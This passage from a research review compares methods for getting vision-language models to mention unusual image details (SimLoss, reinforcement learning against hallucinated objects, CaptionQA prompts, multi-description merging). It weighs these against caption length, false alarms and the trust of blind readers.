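SimLoss matched CapMAS at about 20 times the speed. Jain and colleagues interpret its short captions as conveying the same content more efficiently. However, five of the eight SimLoss captions in their main set of examples break off mid-sentence, which suggests that a limit on output length kept them short. Such a limit could also raise precision by removing the end of the caption, where Lee and colleagues found errors hardest to detect.

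The recall figures are even less informative, because they stayed between 59.5 and 60.2 for every method in the study while average caption length ranged from 115 to 348 words. A measure that barely changes when captions triple in length is unlikely to reflect whether a caption mentions one odd detail.

Whether SimLoss would help with such details is an open question. A phone in Einstein's hand distinguishes the picture from other portraits of him, so the loss could reward the captioning model for keeping it in the caption. But a batch of varied photographs seldom contains two portraits of the same man, and the model can usually tell the photographs apart by setting alone. The embedding model also has to detect the phone.

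One of the examples does contain something unusual, a moose made of driftwood. SimLoss described its antlers and body in detail but mistakenly called it a deer. The more cautious captions avoided this error.

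## Costs in false statements, length and readers' trust

Techniques that make a model mention unusual elements usually also make it write more, guess more or run more often. Much of the harm falls on readers who can't see the picture, because they can't easily tell whether an unusual detail is real or a mistake.

The studies of length below scored plain descriptions for false objects or for the questions that could be answered from them. The studies of readers measured trust and the errors people noticed. Unusual elements appear in both only by chance, so the results help estimate the drawbacks of a fuller description but not how many more unusual elements it would mention.

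### False objects in long captions

In *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning*, Nguyen, Yoon and colleagues (2026) asked two older models for short and detailed captions of COCO photographs. The table shows the percentage of mentioned objects that were not in the photograph, and the percentage of captions that mentioned at least one such object.

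| Prompt | InstructBLIP, false objects | InstructBLIP, captions with one | mPLUG-Owl, false objects | mPLUG-Owl, captions with one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short caption | 2.43 | 3.13 | 22.81 | 60.55 |
| Summary | 4.95 | 6.51 | 22.98 | 61.33 |
| Detailed description | 27.01 | 60.91 | 26.03 | 71.39 |
| Detailed summary | 25.80 | 59.11 | 24.25 | 66.31 |

Nguyen and colleagues describe InstructBLIP's increase as roughly tenfold. Its share of false objects rose elevenfold between the short caption and the detailed description, and fivefold between the two summaries.

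A longer caption names more objects, so it will contain more false ones. But the share of false objects also rose in InstructBLIP's detailed captions, so the objects it added must have been much less reliable than the first few. If a short caption names two objects, and a detailed one repeats them and adds six, about 35% of the added objects would have to be false to match the averages in the table. In CONCOR's test, by contrast, a more descriptive opening hardly changed the share of false objects.

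mPLUG-Owl named a false object in about 60% of its captions even when the prompt asked for a short one. It may have written long captions anyway, so a developer should check that a model actually follows a request for brevity.

Nguyen and colleagues also put warnings against hallucination before the request. This lowered the share of InstructBLIP's captions that named a false object from 59.1% to 45.1%, but it also lowered recall, the share of real objects that the captions named, from 71.3% to 63.1%. Boosting attention to the whole image similarly reduced recall. A model that names fewer objects presumably omits those to which it assigns the lowest probability, and an unexpected object is likely to be one of them.

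Training produced a better balance. Nguyen and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a program scores each caption and adjusts the model to earn higher scores. They used the F1 score of the objects named, because the model could improve a score that only penalised false objects by naming fewer objects. After training, only 17.8% of InstructBLIP's captions named a false object, and coverage was almost unchanged at 70.2%.

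This coverage figure counts only COCO's 80 object types. In a published example showing a skier, the original model invented a snowboarder, spectators and a chairlift. The trained model invented none of these, but it also left out a series of orange flags that the original had apparently described correctly. Flags are not among the 80 types, so mentioning them would not raise the figure, and the same would be true of many unusual elements.

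### What the extra words add

The four prompts in *CaptionQA* help show how much useful information longer captions contain. One asked for a very short caption, one for a detailed description and one for a very long caption. The fourth gave the model a checklist of topics, such as the presence of objects and their colours. The captions averaged 22, 356, 510 and 650 words respectively, according to the paper's supplement. The table shows their scores out of 100 on the benchmark's questions.

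| Model | Very short | Detailed | Very long | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.8 | 79.0 | 81.0 | 80.2 |
| GLM-4.1V 9B | 60.9 | 84.3 | 85.8 | 76.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 52.9 | 81.2 | 81.4 | 74.9 |
| InternVL3.5 38B | 54.3 | 79.6 | 80.1 | 65.3 |
| NVLM-D 72B | 48.7 | 71.8 | 71.1 | 68.2 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 47.1 | 66.0 | 68.8 | 62.9 |

The very short captions were less useful than their scores make them look. When a caption doesn't contain the answer to a four-option question, the model answering from it can still earn 0.30 points by choosing "cannot answer". An empty caption would therefore score about 30 on such questions.

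In *CaptionQA*, detailed captions achieved 99% of the improvement that very long captions made over very short ones. The very long captions added another 154 words but raised the average result by only 0.35%. The paper therefore recommends the plain request, "Describe this image in detail."

That recommendation suits software that reads captions, but it may not suit people. A 356-word description takes about two minutes to read aloud at 180 words a minute. *CaptionQA* tested no descriptions between 22 and 356 words long, so it can't show whether 60 or 100 words would be nearly as useful.

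The checklist produced the longest captions, but they were less useful than the very long captions in 23 of 25 question categories. Models tended to name each topic on the list without describing it properly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost less than a point, but InternVL3.5 lost almost 15. A developer who lists every kind of oddity a model should look for could run into the same problem.

A short caption can mention an unusual element, as in the eight-word "Albert Einstein at a desk, holding a smartphone." A longer description gives the model more chances to mention the phone, but also more chances to describe something that isn't in the image. Choosing better what to mention would avoid this risk, because the model could include the phone in a short caption.

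### False alarms when most pictures are ordinary

A prompt that asks for anything unusual can look accurate in a test and still be wrong most of the time in use. The following calculation is illustrative, and all its figures are invented. Suppose 2% of a person's pictures contain an oddity. The prompt catches 60% of these oddities, but it also makes the model report something odd in 20% of the ordinary pictures. The share of alerts that are right is

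$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.60}{0.02 \times 0.60 + 0.98 \times 0.20} = \frac{0.012}{0.208} \approx 6\%$$

The table applies the same prompt to collections of 10,000 pictures with different shares of oddities.

| Pictures with an oddity | Correct alerts | False alarms | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 120 | 1,960 | 6% |
| 10% | 600 | 1,800 | 25% |
| 50% | 3,000 | 1,000 | 75% |
| 86%, as in *CAVE* | 5,160 | 280 | 95% |
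| 100% | 6,000 | 0 | 100% |

The model performs equally well in every row. Its alerts look reliable in the last two only because those collections contain few or no ordinary pictures that could cause false alarms. Someone who checked ten pictures a day from the first collection would get about two false alarms a day and one correct alert every eight days. They would probably soon start ignoring the alerts.

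If 2% of images contain something unusual, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 20% to about 1.2% for half of the alerts to be right. A badly worded prompt may produce a rate even higher than 20%, since most models in Mayer and colleagues' medical test reported something atypical in most of the typical images.

A two-of-three vote would help somewhat. If the answers were independent, it would catch 65% of the oddities and flag 10% of the ordinary pictures, so 11% of the alerts would be right. But models tend to repeat their errors, so the benefit would probably be smaller.

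A false alarm also does less harm if the description doesn't call the detail unusual. For the lift picture in *CAVE*, "There is a star beside the button for floor 1" is true and harmless, whereas "The panel has an unusual star" is misleading. It may therefore be safer to ask a model to include details that a viewer would notice, without asking it to call them strange. This would not prevent false alarms caused by the model misperceiving the picture.

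### Extra model calls and waiting time

The techniques also differ greatly in how much computing they need. The table shows how much each one adds to the computing needed for one ordinary description, using figures from the preceding sections and from Nguyen and colleagues. The comparison is rough because the studies used different models and computers.

| Technique | Extra work for each description | Work beforehand |
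|---|---|---|
| Request or warning | A sentence or two in the prompt | None |
| Two-of-three vote | Two more answers and a merging step | None |
| Worked examples | Up to 100,000 tokens or more in the prompt | Collecting labelled examples |
| Contrastive decoding | At least one more run for every word; seven runs take 2.5 to 6.7 times as long | None |
| Steering attention | Little, unless the method also compares two runs | Finding the right attention heads |
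| Training | None | About a day on eight graphics processors for Nguyen and colleagues |
| Region-level captions | One call for each region (up to 40 in GroundCap) and a merging step | None, if a detector is available |
| ReflectCAP | Two more calls | Comparing descriptions of 30 images with human ones |
| CapMAS | A check for each claim, plus splitting and rewriting | None |

A search company can run a slow system such as CapMAS overnight, but it may be too slow for a person waiting to learn what is in front of them.

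Running a slow check only on pictures that a fast prompt has flagged would save time. The prompt in the illustrative calculation flags 20.8% of the pictures. With Jain and colleagues' times for the plain model (9 seconds) and CapMAS (115 seconds), the average would be about 31 seconds per picture. But the 40% of oddities that the prompt missed would never get the slow check.

### Readers who explain away a strange caption

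People who can't see a picture often judge a caption by how well it fits what they already know. In *Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images*, MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues (2017) first studied this with six blind Twitter users, who read 14 posts with automatic captions after being warned that some would be wrong. Four captions were completely wrong, and four others left out something important.

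The participants still tended to believe the captions. When a caption didn't fit its post, they made up an explanation that connected the two. For example, Hillary Clinton posted about whether America's best days were over, with a photograph of herself walking onto a stage, but the caption described a man doing a skateboard trick. One participant supposed that he was an older man, which would have suited the message.

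MacLeod and colleagues then tested different ways of expressing doubt with 100 blind and visually impaired people. Each caption came with either the chance that it was right ("There's an 80% chance that's a cat") or the chance that it was wrong ("There's a 20% chance I'm wrong"). Some participants were given percentages, and others were given phrases such as "I'm really confident".

Stressing the chance of error made people more sceptical of captions that didn't fit the post. Their average trust in these captions was 1.8 on a three-point scale, compared with 2.0 when the wording stressed the chance of being right. They rated the captions' helpfulness for understanding the image 3.4 out of 5, compared with 3.8. For captions that did fit, the helpfulness rating was 4.0, compared with 3.8. Results were similar whether the wording gave the chance as a percentage or a phrase. MacLeod and colleagues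 therefore recommend wording that stresses possible error.

These effects are small, and a caption can fit its post without being accurate. Of the four best-fitting captions, two were wrong, describing otters as a bear and pasta with basil as food with broccoli. The other two left out what made the picture funny. One described three cats staring menacingly from a kitchen counter as "a cat sitting on a counter next to a window". The warning about errors therefore made people rate wrong or incomplete captions as more helpful.

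Readers seldom detect omissions. The cat caption, for example, fits the post well enough that someone who can't see the picture has no reason to question it.

The experiment also can't show how readers react to a true report of something strange, because the four captions that fitted their posts worst were all at least partly wrong. The nearest case was a caption that put Donald Trump on a table among plates of food, where the photograph showed a cut-out of his head on a dinner table. MacLeod and colleagues left this caption out of the comparison because it fitted its post only moderately well. A warning would probably also make readers doubt the true statement that Einstein is holding a smartphone.

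Rewording a caption can't correct a model's misplaced confidence. For a photograph of an alligator crossing a golf course, the captioning system gave a 98% chance that it showed a horse on a green field. The post mentioned the alligator, so a careful reader could have spotted the error. But a reader who had the caption alone would have seen the chance of a mistake put at only 2%, even in the wording that stressed error.

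### Which details readers look for

*Investigating Use Cases of AI-Powered Scene Description Applications* (Gonzalez, Collins and colleagues, 2024) reports a two-week diary study in which 16 blind and low-vision people photographed their surroundings with an app and recorded what they wanted to know each time. Participants often wanted to identify an object or learn about its features. Some wanted to avoid touching dangerous or disgusting things, or to check whether anyone else was there. The study suggests that blind readers with these goals might want a description to mention an unusual element, since it can matter more to them than the rest of the scene.

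On average, participants rated their satisfaction with the descriptions at 2.76 out of 5 and their trust at 2.43 out of 4. These ratings didn't always match the descriptions' accuracy, because people could sometimes work out what they needed from a partly wrong description. The app used an image-analysis model from Microsoft, so the scores are a poor guide to current VLMs.

In *It's trained by non-disabled people*, Garg, Tang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 86 blind and low-vision people who used AI to identify products such as food and medicine. The respondents rated how often they encountered different errors, from 1 (never) to 6 (very frequently).

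| Error in the caption | Average frequency |
|---|---|
| Accurate, but missing critical information | 3.82 |
| Only partly correct | 3.32 |
| Not accurate | 3.24 |
| Extra, incorrect details | 3.01 |
| Completely made up | 2.66 |

Omissions were thus the problem people reported most often. One respondent wanted the colour name of a lipstick, and the caption gave everything else. But people can report only the errors they notice, and they may never notice an invented detail, even though they will notice when a colour they wanted is missing. More than half of the respondents said they checked captions with a sighted person rarely or less often. The survey could therefore have missed many false details, as well as many omissions of things nobody thought to ask about.

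Some false details are dangerous. One respondent's app identified canned pears as peaches, to which her husband was severely allergic. A prompt that leads a model to include more uncertain details could increase such errors, while one that leads it to include fewer could remove the detail the reader needs.

Garg and colleagues also tested four models on 1,859 product photographs taken by blind people. GPT-4.1 correctly identified 98.5% of products in clear photographs, but 74.9% in photographs that were blurred, badly framed, rotated or otherwise flawed. Llama 3.2 90B's accuracy fell from 86.1% to 44.1%.

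Some of the errors seem to come from the models' priors, although the study didn't test for this. Two models identified a rotated box of Select Choice granola bars as Quaker, a better-known brand. Models rely more on their priors when a photograph is unclear, so tests on clear, generated pictures may underestimate how often models miss or misreport oddities in photographs taken by blind people.

### Comparing several descriptions

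Some blind people check a description by running the same picture through several apps. Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025), in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, built a system that automates this. It gets three descriptions from each of GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and another model merges them. The merged description can give alternatives with their level of support, such as a table top of "marble (56%) or glass (33%) or wood (11%)". A separate summary lists what the descriptions agree on, what they disagree on and what only one of them mentions.

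Fifteen blind and low-vision people looked for unreliable claims in descriptions of nine difficult pictures. For each picture, they read a single description, a list of all nine descriptions, or the merged version with its summary. The table shows the results.

| Measure | Single description | List of nine | Merged version and summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims flagged per picture | 0.53 | 2.24 | 2.62 |
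| Correct flags (false or speculative claims) | 18 | 69 | 91 |
| Mistaken flags | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Perceived reliability, out of 7 | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |

People made more mistaken flags when they could compare descriptions, but mistaken flags made up a smaller share of the total. With the merged version, 91 of 104 flags were correct, compared with 18 of 23 for a single description. (These counts exclude flags about matters of opinion and irrelevant comments.)

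The improvement is also partly due to nine descriptions containing more errors to find than one. The pictures were chosen for their ambiguity, so lower trust was appropriate. On easier pictures, the same display might make people doubt accurate descriptions.

This method is better than a vote at keeping unusual elements. If only one of the nine descriptions mentions Einstein's smartphone, a vote deletes it, but the summary lists it as a unique mention.

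When several descriptions are merged into one, readers may reject an unusual element that only a few of them mention. Of the claims that participants flagged in the merged version, 94% were flagged for inconsistency. Suppose an image shows Einstein with a smartphone, but seven descriptions give him a notebook and only two give him the smartphone. The merged version would read "a notebook (78%) or a smartphone (22%)", and most readers would probably believe he has a notebook. Models trained on similar material can share the same prior, so their agreement isn't independent evidence.

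### How to word doubt about something unusual

The results suggest that a model should attach doubt to a particular claim. "There's a 20% chance I'm wrong" applies to the whole caption, even if only the object in Einstein's hand is uncertain. Chen and colleagues' merged version shows which detail is in dispute. Garg and colleagues suggest leaving out only the parts of a caption on which the model's answers are inconsistent. This would work badly for oddities, because the model might well leave out the smartphone.

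A description also needs to distinguish "unusual" from "uncertain". "He seems to be holding a smartphone" may suggest that the model can't see the object clearly. "He is holding a smartphone, which is out of place in a picture of Einstein" makes clear that the mismatch is in the picture, so readers have less reason to dismiss it as a mistake. If the model is unsure, the description could say "a flat, dark object, probably a smartphone", which gives the visible evidence along with the guess. None of these studies tested such wordings on real oddities.

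Even a well-worded hedge is useful only if it reflects the model's actual uncertainty. Garg and colleagues note that current VLMs express uncertainty poorly, and may sound confident when they are unsure or hedge when they are right. Frequent hedging can also irritate people. One participant in MacLeod and colleagues' study mocked a caption that only "thinks" it sees pasta and broccoli.

### A short description with an optional second look

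Alt text is the description of a web page image that screen readers read aloud. The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, the main international standard, require it to serve the same purpose as the image but set no maximum length. Many style guides suggest about 125 characters, or roughly 20 words. For complex images such as charts, the World Wide Web Consortium, which publishes the standard, advises a short description and a longer one that readers can open.

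The right amount of detail also depends on where the picture appears. Gonzalez and colleagues cite interviews with 28 blind and low-vision screen reader users, whose preferences differed between news sites, shopping sites and blogs. In a post that jokes about a badly made sandwich, the tiny piece of ham is the point of the picture. In a supermarket catalogue, the reader may care more about the brand and ingredients.

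A twenty-word description can mention one unusual element, but *CaptionQA*'s results show that it leaves out much else. *Captioning Images Taken by People Who Are Blind* (2020) found that human-written captions answered at least a third of the questions blind photographers had asked about their pictures. That is useful, but many questions may remain unanswered, so readers also need a way to ask for more.

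For the Einstein picture, the first description could be "Albert Einstein at a desk, holding a smartphone." A surprised reader could ask what makes the object look like a phone, have the model describe an enlarged crop of the hand, or compare several descriptions. There is some evidence that exploring a picture this way makes people more careful. *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026), a paper on descriptions for blind people who make 3D models, cites an earlier system, ImageExplorer. With it, blind participants who explored pictures by touch, in layers of detail, became more sceptical of AI errors than those who read captions.

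Making the second look optional would also limit the computation needed. Chen and colleagues' comparison needs eight more descriptions and at least two further steps to merge and summarise them. If readers requested it for one picture in twenty, the average would be about 1.5 model calls per picture instead of 11.

The second look would still take readers' time. Nearly half of Garg and colleagues' respondents already needed two to four minutes to get the information they wanted about a product, and most had to take two or three photographs. Readers are unlikely to ask for more about a picture that seems ordinary, such as one described as "Albert Einstein at a desk", so the short description itself has to mention the smartphone.
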